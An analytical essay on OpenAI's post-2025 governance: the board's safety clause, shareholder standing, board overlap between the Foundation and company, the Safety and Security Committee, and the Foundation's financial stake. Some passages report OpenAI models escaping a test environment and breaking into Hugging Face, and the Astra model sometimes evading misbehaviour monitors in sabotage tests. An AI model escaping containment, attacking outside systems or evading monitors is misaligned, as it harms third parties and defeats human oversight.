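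The clause's biggest weakness seems to be that a clever director can usually restate a forbidden reason as a permitted one. The clause probably still has some effect, because directors cannot openly cite the share price in a safety discussion without creating minutes or emails that could be used against them. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the Safety and Security Committee reached its important decisions. Without such records, it would be very hard to prove what anyone had considered.

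The wording of the mission matters too, since directors may consider only the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the mission statement on its annual tax form six times in nine filings, and that the 2025 form dropped the last references to safety. These changes should not affect what directors owe, because the California memorandum ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation.

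Read literally, the charity's certificate makes work on safe development optional. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, read out the 2020 version. It says the charity's specific purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that the charity "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave a firmer version, in which humanity benefits "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology", but a court would start from the certificate. It is hard to see how dangerous AGI could benefit all of humanity, but directors could disagree in good faith about how much risk is worth taking.

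The attorneys general describe the clause as covering the company's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee. Their description does not mention the managers and engineers who make most day-to-day safety decisions. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a duty to the mission that bound officers as well as directors.

The gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The group rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the safety clause. Even that cautious rating is hard to support on the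 public evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these choices reached the board or whether money influenced them. The clause governs what directors may consider, so poor judgment by engineers does not breach it. Directors also have a general duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks, and a claim that they failed to do so would fit these facts better.

### Which decisions count as safety and security

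Neither attorney general's account of the clause defines "safety and security issues", but both include everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. The Delaware announcement refers to the OpenAI enterprise "and its technology", which makes it clearer that harm from a model a customer is using can count. Not For Private Gain, which has studied the certificate, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets the phrase.

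The committee may be able to decide for itself whether a matter falls under the clause. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's letters, told 80,000 Hours that there was "at least an argument" for this. If Whitmer is right, the committee could bring a doubtful matter under the clause by taking it up. A judge would presumably set some limit, so that the committee could not, for example, make the price of a subscription a safety issue by voting on it.

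Delaying a profitable model because it might be dangerous clearly falls under the clause, so directors who weighed the lost sales would be breaking the rule. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays. Holding a model back only to avoid undercutting one of the company's own products would be an ordinary business decision. The clause should also apply to a release that goes ahead on schedule if somebody has raised a serious safety concern, because the board is then deciding a safety question even if it does nothing.

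Suppose the company wants to loosen an age check in ChatGPT because it is putting off new users. That change surely falls within the committee's published remit, which covers "model development and deployment", because the age check determines what the model will say to a 14-year-old. Protecting children is also plainly a safety matter. A company lawyer could argue that a sign-up screen is neither development nor deployment, though the argument would be weak. The California memorandum contains a separate promise to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers, but it names no particular measure, so OpenAI could perhaps drop one and keep the rest. The safety clause is the better protection here, but only if the change reaches the board, and a product team might well make it without asking.

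Whether to show advertisements in ChatGPT at all is mostly a question of money and taste, so directors should balance shareholders' interests with the mission. They could approve advertising for the revenue, or refuse it because it would annoy users or degrade the product. But the details could raise safety issues. If the company proposed training the model to steer people in distress toward a sponsor's product, the board would have to judge that proposal on the mission alone. It might have to decide both questions at one meeting, counting the revenue for the first and ignoring it for the second. That is awkward, but directors can do it if someone separates the questions in advance.

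A military contract is a harder case, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. Military use can put lives at risk, and a contract may set which safeguards the model keeps and how much OpenAI can see of its use. The sensible reading is that terms that remove safeguards or allow dangerous uses come under the clause, while the choice of customer and the price call for balancing. In practice, the price may depend on those terms, which would make it hard for directors to ignore the revenue when judging them. A company could instead treat the deal as an ordinary sale, or say that "security" in the clause means protecting OpenAI's models from theft and misuse, not national defense.

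OpenAI's lobbying against a safety law would probably fall outside the clause. One could reasonably argue otherwise, because a bill requiring outsiders to test OpenAI's models concerns their safety, and the phrase "related to the OpenAI enterprise" is broad. But lobbying does not itself make a model safer or more dangerous, and the official accounts of the clause do not mention it. Not For Private Gain says the clause does not explicitly extend to lobbying, even though a broad reading would help its case. So the board can probably consider the cost of compliance when it decides whether to fight a bill. Of the six cases, this is where the clause's limits seem hardest to defend, because the company could weaken outside checks for commercial reasons without breaking the rule.

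Spending on computing power is a business decision when directors choose how many data centers to build or which supplier to use, but it becomes a safety decision when they choose whether to start a training run that could produce dangerous abilities, or how much computing power to give safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the company's own "critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. A decision like that clearly belongs under the clause. Buying computing power also affects safety indirectly, because a company committed to huge bills needs large revenue to pay them, and a later delay costs it more. Directors can make that commitment on commercial grounds, without breaking any rule, and then find that a cautious decision threatens the company's survival, at which point they can truthfully say they are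 worried about the mission.

### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The Delaware Code applies this minimum to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action". A derivative suit is one that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) covered only that kind, so other kinds of suit may have offered a way around the minimum until the legislature changed the law.

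At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft hold far more than that. Amazon's $50 billion would have bought about 5.9% of the company in that round, and Nvidia and SoftBank would have about 3.5% each, if all the money has arrived. Smaller holders could pool their shares, but employees and funds would need many others to join them.

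At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 2% stake would be worth $20 billion. After a listing, the minimum would fall to $2 million, one ten-thousandth of that. A moderately rich individual could meet it, as could almost any pension fund that bought the stock, or 200 people together with $10,000 of shares each.

Shareholders would face other obstacles in a derivative suit. They must normally have owned their stock when the board made the decision they object to, so people who bought at the IPO could not challenge earlier decisions. They must also ask the board to bring the claim itself, or show that asking would be pointless. They would then have to overcome the protection that section 365(b) gives directors. In late 2025 Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission this way, although the form had existed since 2013.

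Shareholders could sue the board for neglecting either profit or the mission. Profit-minded shareholders could argue that the board gave too little weight to their financial interests when it turned down advertising or a government contract. They could also argue that directors mislabeled a business decision as a safety decision to avoid considering shareholders at all. The lack of a published definition separating the two would help their case. A mission-minded advocacy group could raise $2 million, buy shares, and claim that the board ignored the public benefit when it decided to lobby against a safety bill.

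Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the safety clause made a suit for the mission more likely to succeed. This seems right, because a court can enforce a ban on considering profit more easily than it can decide whether directors weighed three interests properly. A shareholder with a single share could also argue that the $2 million minimum does not apply to such a suit, because Section 367 covers actions to enforce the balancing requirement and the safety clause replaces balancing with a different rule. Lawyers may well disagree about this, since the podcast's summary is written as if a 2% bloc would have to bring the case. The uncertainty exists whether or not the company is listed.

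Most suits of either kind would probably fail if they went to judgment. They could still matter, because plaintiffs whose case survives the early stages can obtain the company's internal documents, and directors may change a decision to avoid that. It is hard to say which side would sue more. Investors who want money may prefer to sue the company for misleading them, because they can recover their own losses that way, whereas money won in a derivative suit usually goes to the company. Advocates do not need damages and may be satisfied with a court order or embarrassing emails. The attorneys general have separate powers through the Foundation and do not depend on section 367.

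### Whether the clause should cover more

Not For Private Gain calls the rule that the mission comes first on safety a "critical foundational requirement", but regrets that it does not cover other decisions where commercial interests might conflict with the mission. In its May 2025 letter, the group wanted the mission to come ahead of shareholders' interests in every decision. It argued that the old subsidiary already worked that way, so anything less would be a demotion for the mission. It also called the ordinary balancing duty "toothless in practice", because only large shareholders could enforce it and none ever had. A listing would weaken the point about large shareholders, because a $2 million holding would then be enough to enforce the duty, and that is not a large holding in a company of this size.

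OpenAI (2025) defended the new form in its own letter to California's attorney general that month. It accused the group's allies of "serious misconceptions" about the company's commitment to its founding principles and about the law, and described a public benefit corporation as purpose-driven. This defense does not really answer the objection, because a company can have a purpose and still be free to put it second.

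On the podcast, Wiblin offered Whitmer a better argument for balancing. If OpenAI is at least as careful as its competitors, the world may be better off with OpenAI at the frontier, and staying there takes hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors may refuse to provide that money if directors must disregard them on every question, so it could be reasonable to keep firm control of the most important issues and relax it elsewhere. Whitmer did not find this crazy, but replied that OpenAI had not seemed to have much trouble raising money under the old rules, and that outsiders lacked the information to settle the point.

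The evidence since then is only partly helpful. Investors committed $122 billion in March 2026 with the safety clause in force, so the clause evidently did not deter them, but they might have reacted differently to a rule covering every decision. SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment in 2025 conditional on a restructuring, which suggests that the old terms made investors somewhat reluctant. Those terms also included the cap on returns, which may have bothered investors more than the directors' duties did.

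Leaving most decisions to balancing is also practical, because the mission gives directors little help in setting a subscription price or choosing an office. If they could consider only the mission in such decisions, they would have to describe every commercial choice as a service to humanity, and that habit might make their safety reasoning less honest too. One of the podcast's listeners argued that OpenAI had behaved like a normal technology company for years under the old subsidiary, whose rules put the mission first in everything, and Whitmer largely accepted the description.

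A modest extension seems easier to defend than either a rule covering every decision or leaving "safety and security" undefined. The certificate could define the term to include lobbying on AI safety laws, contracts that remove a model's safeguards, and changes to protections for children. Directors would still balance the mission against shareholders' interests when deciding on prices, advertising in general and the purchase of computing power. The company could make the change, with the Foundation's approval, when it restates its certificate for an IPO. A definition would also help investors, who would learn before buying which decisions the board must make without considering their returns.

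## Whether the Foundation acts independently of the company

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation overruled the company, most of the people voting to do so would be reversing a decision they had made or accepted as company directors. They have the legal power to do this, but it is much harder to judge whether they would, because both boards meet in private and OpenAI publishes almost nothing about their disagreements.

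### Who sits on the two boards

OpenAI had promised that by 28 October 2026 a second Foundation director, in addition to Zico Kolter, would have no seat on the company's board. Seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer at the company.

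| Director | Background | Foundation board | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Technology executive | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Member | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Member | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Member | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Member | Member |
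| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Member | Member |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Member | Member |
| David Vélez | Founder of the bank Nubank | Member | Member |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Member | Member |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist, Carnegie Mellon University | Member | Observer |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Member | Observer |

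This list adds the later appointments to the eight directors who served at closing, and assumes nobody has left. The total matches the eleven directors counted in *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring. The review concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

The overlap between the two boards supports that grade. OpenAI had planned for an existing director to give up a company seat and serve only the Foundation. That would have cut the share of the Foundation's eight directors who also sit on the company's board from 88% to 75%. Instead, the Foundation brought in Christiano from outside, and Vélez and Vince joined both boards, so the share is now 82%.

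The change in voting power is a little larger. In October 2025, a majority of the Foundation's board was five, so Kolter needed four of the seven shared directors to win a vote. A majority is now six, so Kolter and Christiano together still need four shared directors, but out of nine. They cannot win if the shared directors all oppose them.

Altman, the company's chief executive, is one of the nine Foundation directors, so he has a vote on the board that appoints the directors who supervise him. OpenAI described all the other Foundation directors at closing as independent. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that some of them had ties to OpenAI through other organizations.

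Christiano does not look like a compliant choice. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by mid-November Christiano's estimate for an AI takeover was closer to 10%. Christiano also said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He was speaking as a private citizen, and OpenAI is not known to have taken the advice.

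*OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment as a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing looks convenient, but a company that only wanted to fill the seat could have found someone much less outspoken.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most specific power over the company belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it and Altman was a member, so the chief executive was helping to review his own company's safety. Altman left that September, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, and Kolter became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

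If those four have stayed, Christiano's arrival gives the committee five members. Shared directors would then hold three of the five seats and could outvote Kolter and Christiano. But the two would need only one ally on the committee, compared with four on the full board, so an independent decision is most likely to come from the committee. A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, so the shared directors could probably change the balance if they disliked the committee's decisions. The attorneys general protected only the chair's independence, by requiring that the chair not sit on the company's board.

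Under the terms published by the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee reviews OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can require extra safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, a company policy that ties each level of dangerous ability to the precautions OpenAI must take. The power to halt a release that meets the framework is valuable because the company writes the framework and could loosen it.

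In an Associated Press interview carried by UNB, Kolter said the committee's remit covered more than "existential threats". It ranges from models that could help design weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that might harm users' mental health.

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, as well as any other safety and security information they get. This keeps him as well informed as a voting director, but if managers keep a problem from the board, they keep it from him too. The Foundation also has access to the company's research, models and employees, so the committee could question engineers directly, though it would need to know what to ask.

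Outsiders cannot check the exact scope of the committee's authority. The California memorandum requires the committee's powers to be consistent with its practice before the recapitalization. According to Not For Private Gain, a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024 (a resolution that all the directors sign instead of voting at a meeting) apparently describes that practice. OpenAI is not known to have published it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the full board may reverse a halt, or whether using a model inside OpenAI counts as releasing it. InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026) described the committee as having the final say on releases, which would be the strongest power it could have.

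### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays. OpenAI is not known to have said publicly which models the requests concerned or whether its managers objected. If managers also wanted the delays, the requests would be weak evidence of the Foundation's independence.

OpenAI's best-known delay came three months later. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the decision to the Preparedness Framework and did not mention the committee. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

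The committee may have pressed for this delay or merely approved it. Either way, the company's own rules already required it to slow down, so Astra did not test the committee's power to stop a model that those rules would allow.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model, which might have been a reason to use that power. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the systems watching for misbehavior. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor and added monitoring to its public release, so the committee could reasonably have let the release go ahead. But the overview does not mention the committee or give its reasons.

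The committee's part in the response to the Hugging Face breach is better documented, but it seems to have been mostly supervisory. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility on 21 July and later said that the committee was overseeing its review. The company had tightened its controls, which slowed research, and regularly briefed the committee on the controls and their effects. Nothing in this account shows the committee ordering or rejecting a control.

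The power to halt releases would not have prevented the breach. It happened during testing, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's power to require safeguards during development probably covered the tests, but the committee could use that power only if it knew that something was wrong.

*The New York Times* reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Nobody has shown that these warnings reached the committee. If they did, the committee's inaction would need explaining, but if they did not, the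 problem was a lack of information, which a more independent committee would also have faced.

OpenAI conceded in its August technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Kolter had still not commented publicly on the incidents when Christiano joined in September.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

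In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organization that OpenAI had asked to assess the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations. The company did not disclose specifics or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

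In a joint letter on 8 October, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it.

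There is not enough public information to say who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information and may have evidence it cannot release. It also dismissed two people who had been investigating its most embarrassing safety failure, without publicly explaining what they did. The letter warned that abrupt dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak up.

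That fear would weaken the Foundation even if every dismissal was justified. The committee has a few part-time members and learns about problems largely from the company's staff and outside evaluators. It was also overseeing the investigation that two of the three researchers had worked on. As far as is known, OpenAI has not said whether the committee reviewed the dismissals or spoke to the researchers before they left.

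Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, took the dismissals as a sign that outsiders learn only what the labs choose to disclose about safety failures. The committee is better placed than the public because it can demand information. The Foundation could also help by giving employees a confidential way to reach Kolter without going through their managers, which wouldn't require changing any legal document.

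### The dismissal of Altman in 2023

The charity has openly overruled the company's leadership once. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the charity's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days, the board had to take him back.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, explained the decision in a video deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. She described a nonprofit that was supposed to withstand investor pressure, but whose board depended on the organization's leaders to keep it informed.

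The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so, but it could not make the staff stay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left, according to California Insider. With about nine in ten employees threatening to leave, the directors could either take Altman back or keep control of a company with few employees left.

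Altman's firing is limited evidence of how employees would react if the board held back a model. The board gave the public little explanation, and the dispute was about Altman's honesty with the directors, not about whether a particular model was dangerous. Employees might well accept a two-month delay, which would be a much smaller disruption than losing a popular chief executive. Still, a halt that threatened the value of their shares could provoke some of the same resistance.

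The episode also changed the board. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo still serves. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The appointments of Kolter and Christiano partly address that concern.

In one respect, the charity was in a stronger position in 2023 than it is now. Its directors then put the mission first in every decision, while the directors it now shares with the company must also balance shareholders' interests on most matters. Today's board may therefore be less likely to challenge the company's management, as the 2023 board did unsuccessfully.

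### The votes needed to dismiss the chief executive

Dismissing Altman also seems to take more votes than before. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk, analyzed the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough.

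This account needs some caution because Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter summarizing court documents. Piedmont Exedra's report of Schizer's testimony does not mention the rule, but that proves little because Shopifreaks says the documents were released the Sunday after he testified. Musk's side was also paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, though that would be a poor reason to doubt a description of a bylaw that OpenAI could easily contradict.

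A bigger problem is the newsletter's claim that Altman would need only two other directors on his side to keep the job. At closing the company had six non-employee directors, so a two-thirds vote would take four. If two backed Altman, the other four could still dismiss him. The claim is correct only if the rule requires more than two thirds, or if Altman's own vote counts.

The difference matters less now that the board is larger. If all eight of Altman's fellow directors are non-employees, a two-thirds threshold requires six votes to dismiss him, so three supporters could block his dismissal. Under a simple majority, he would need four.

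The Foundation could get around the rule by replacing the directors who protect Altman and having the company's board vote again. That would take six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. If Altman votes there too, he needs five allies to block it. So three friendly directors could protect him from the company's board, but not from a majority of the Foundation's board. Replacing the directors would be slow and very public, and employees and investors would have time to organize as they did in 2023.

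Schizer testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a charity's board, and that dismissal is appropriate if the chief executive is not advancing the mission. A two-thirds rule makes dismissal harder. It could also keep impatient directors from dismissing a chief executive who delayed a lucrative model. The rule, as Shopifreaks describes it, does not distinguish between these cases.

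### The argument that the control is illusory

Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the Foundation's power over the company's directors could turn out to be "effectively meaningless". The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Outside safety and security, the Foundation controls the company mainly by appointing and removing its directors.
2. Most of the people who hold that power are themselves directors of the company.
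3. When the mission conflicts with the company's commercial interests, people who serve on both boards will tend to favor the company.
4. Directors who favor the company's decision will not remove themselves or their colleagues for making it.
5. The Foundation will therefore not use its power when the mission most needs it.

The argument depends on the claim that shared directors will favor the company. *Not For Private Gain* treated this as a possibility, arguing that the power would be meaningless if the directors ended up loyal mainly to the company. It did not accuse them of bad faith, but argued that even conscientious directors would find it hard to keep their two roles apart. *OpenAI Report Card* goes further, claiming that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put the mission first and that a year of its behavior has proved this.

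There are good reasons to suspect that the Foundation favors the company. Directors who help set the company's commercial plans will naturally find those plans sensible when they review them for the Foundation. They get much of their information from the company's managers, and the Foundation's wealth grows with the share price. On the other hand, most of the directors have careers and reputations outside OpenAI, and the committee has asked for at least two delays. The behavior that *OpenAI Report Card* relies on cannot show whether the Foundation acts independently, because outsiders rarely see a decision in which the two boards' interests clearly diverged.

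OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and the business aligned and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a wholly separate charity board would know less about the company and might block decisions it did not understand or hear about problems too late. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they could not rely on what they were told.

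But OpenAI's observer seats weaken this defense. Kolter attends the company's board meetings and reads the board papers without owing the company's shareholders anything, so a director can be well informed without a vote on both boards. The defense also assumes that the mission and profit usually call for the same decisions. That may be true, but the Foundation's control is needed only when they conflict.

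"Illusory" is too strong a word for the whole arrangement. The Foundation's powers effectively stop Microsoft or a future group of public shareholders from choosing the board. They do much less to restrain the company's own directors, especially on matters such as lobbying, where the Foundation has no veto and would have to replace people to change a decision. The argument that the Foundation's control is illusory is weaker on safety, because the committee can halt a release without removing anyone.

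OpenAI could largely answer the objection without changing its certificate. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their company seats and became observers, six of the Foundation's eleven votes would belong to directors without a seat on the company's board. The company would probably need to recruit replacements, which would also give it some directors who don't review their own decisions as members of the Foundation's board.

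### Five indicators, one year on

In the same November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain listed five signs that would show whether OpenAI was using the new structure to advance the mission. The public evidence by early December 2026 is only enough to score these signs roughly.

| Indicator | Public evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directors take their two sets of duties seriously | No known account of how they keep the roles apart | Cannot tell |
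| The Foundation appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise | Christiano joined in September 2026 | Met |
| The Foundation appoints an independent and qualified chief executive | No known appointment | Apparently not met |
| The committee gets enough staff and experts | Christiano adds expertise; no known figures for staff or budget | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI becomes more transparent | Detailed reports on models and incidents, but not on the committee's authority | Partly met |

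Christiano clearly has the expertise for his appointment. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and so far he has acted independently. Some critics might object to his four years at OpenAI, but since leaving in 2021 he has criticized the whole industry's safety record, including OpenAI's.

The Foundation has no known chief executive, which is worrying because the job of overseeing the company then falls to directors with other commitments. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano has the government post, in which he must stay out of anything involving OpenAI. Not For Private Gain called for a chief executive with deep knowledge of AI safety and independence from the company, a requirement that ruled out Altman. Such a person could oversee the company full time and owe nothing to its shareholders.

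The committee's resources also matter, because the company has thousands of employees and a few part-time directors cannot check their work without help. OpenAI brought the research groups METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face review, along with the security firm CrowdStrike. But they were working with the company, and it is unclear whether the committee can hire experts who report only to it.

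OpenAI has been more open about its models than about who makes decisions on them. It published unflattering findings about Astra and admitted missing early signs of the Hugging Face breach. But it is not known to have released any of the three things Not For Private Gain asked it to release immediately: the 2024 document on the committee's powers, the terms of the Foundation's warrant, and a plan for carrying out the Charter's promise to assist a rival close to AGI. The 2024 document should be the easiest to publish, since it presumably contains no technical secrets, and investors would have good reason to read it before an IPO.

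## The Foundation's financial stake in the share price

Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so even a Foundation director with no seat on the company's board has a reason to care about the share price. These ordinary shares are separate from the Class N stock, which would still give the Foundation control of the board if it sold all its ordinary shares. But owning the ordinary shares could affect how the Foundation uses that control, because halting a model might reduce their value, and after a listing the size of the loss would be public.

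### What the Foundation owns and what it gives away

Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025), six weeks before the recapitalization closed, that the Foundation's stake would exceed $100 billion. At closing it was 26% of the company, or about $130 billion. *The New York Times* reported on 1 December 2026, from a tax filing it had obtained, that the Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), about $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to OpenAI shares. The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

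The rights are presumably the warrant, since OpenAI has described no other right to more shares. The total is certainly out of date, because the March 2026 funding round cut the Foundation's percentage to about 22% but raised the share price. The Foundation's ordinary shares alone were then worth about $190 billion.

The Foundation's grants have been tiny in comparison. It awarded about $41 million in 2025, including $40.5 million to 208 community organizations in a single December round, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

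The grants have since grown. In March 2026 the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, community programs and AI resilience (protecting society from the risks of AI), according to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). Some of this counts toward the $25 billion that Taylor pledged in October 2025 for curing diseases and AI resilience. The pledge has no public timetable, but at $1 billion a year it would take 25 years to fulfill.

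The law does not require the Foundation to pay out money faster. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains how the Foundation kept its public charity status after the recapitalization. The Foundation also has practical reasons for starting slowly. In August it described its team as still small and was hiring for more than 20 roles.

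### The warrant

OpenAI says the warrant will give the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price increases more than tenfold "after 15 years". On that wording, only the price at the end of the period, in about October 2040, would count. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, takes the phrase to mean within 15 years, so the Foundation could earn the extra shares as soon as the price had risen more than tenfold, perhaps in 2030.

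OpenAI's wording is probably more accurate, because the same page says the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds a set price "at expiration (15 years)". But the page also calls the set price a "milestone", which sounds like something the company could reach early. OpenAI has not published the contract, which would settle the question.

As a hypothetical example, suppose such a warrant covers 100 million shares at a set price of $1,000, and the company pays any gain in shares. If the share price at expiration is $990, the Foundation gets nothing. If it is $1,250, the gain is $250 per share, or $25 billion in total, which the company pays with 20 million shares. At $2,000, the Foundation gets 50 million shares.

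OpenAI has not disclosed the warrant's number of shares, set price or formula, nor has it said whether the Foundation may sell the warrant or what happens to it if another company buys OpenAI. *The Information* reported, citing a person involved in the restructuring talks, that the warrant could give the Foundation stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's valuation reached $5 trillion. The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is presumably an estimate of the warrant's value at the end of 2025.

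A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The warrant depends on the price per share, so if OpenAI kept issuing new shares, the company's total value would have to rise more than tenfold. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion at closing, so a tenfold rise with no new shares would have required a valuation of $5 trillion. The shares sold in March 2026 raise that to about $5.8 trillion.

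### Whether the stake favors speed

Based on figures from the end of 2025, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation about $14 billion on its equity alone, roughly 340 times what it gave away that year. A long delay to an important model could plausibly cause such a fall. Directors who hope to fund Alzheimer's research for decades might therefore hesitate to order a delay.

Not For Private Gain made a version of this argument about the warrant. It raised the concern that a reward for tenfold growth would lead the Foundation to favor speed when the public needed caution, and might bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions on releasing models. This concern is more serious if the share price must pass the tenfold mark within 15 years. If only the price in 2040 counts, releasing a model two months early gains the Foundation almost nothing through the warrant.

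On either reading, though, the warrant rewards risk-taking. It pays nothing if the share price only triples, so its holder has little to lose from a gamble that might either multiply the price or ruin the company. The ordinary shares do not create this incentive, because they lose value if the company does badly. They are worth about five times as much as the warrant, so they should matter more to the Foundation.

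OpenAI's main reply, as Taylor put it, is that the more the company succeeds, the more money the charity will have for its work. That is true, and some of the money is supposed to pay for independent testing of AI models. But the reply is a weak answer to the charge of bias, because it gives directors a respectable reason to want a higher share price. The safety clause forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety questions, but the Foundation is itself a stockholder, and by Taylor's argument directors could count its financial interest as future grants.

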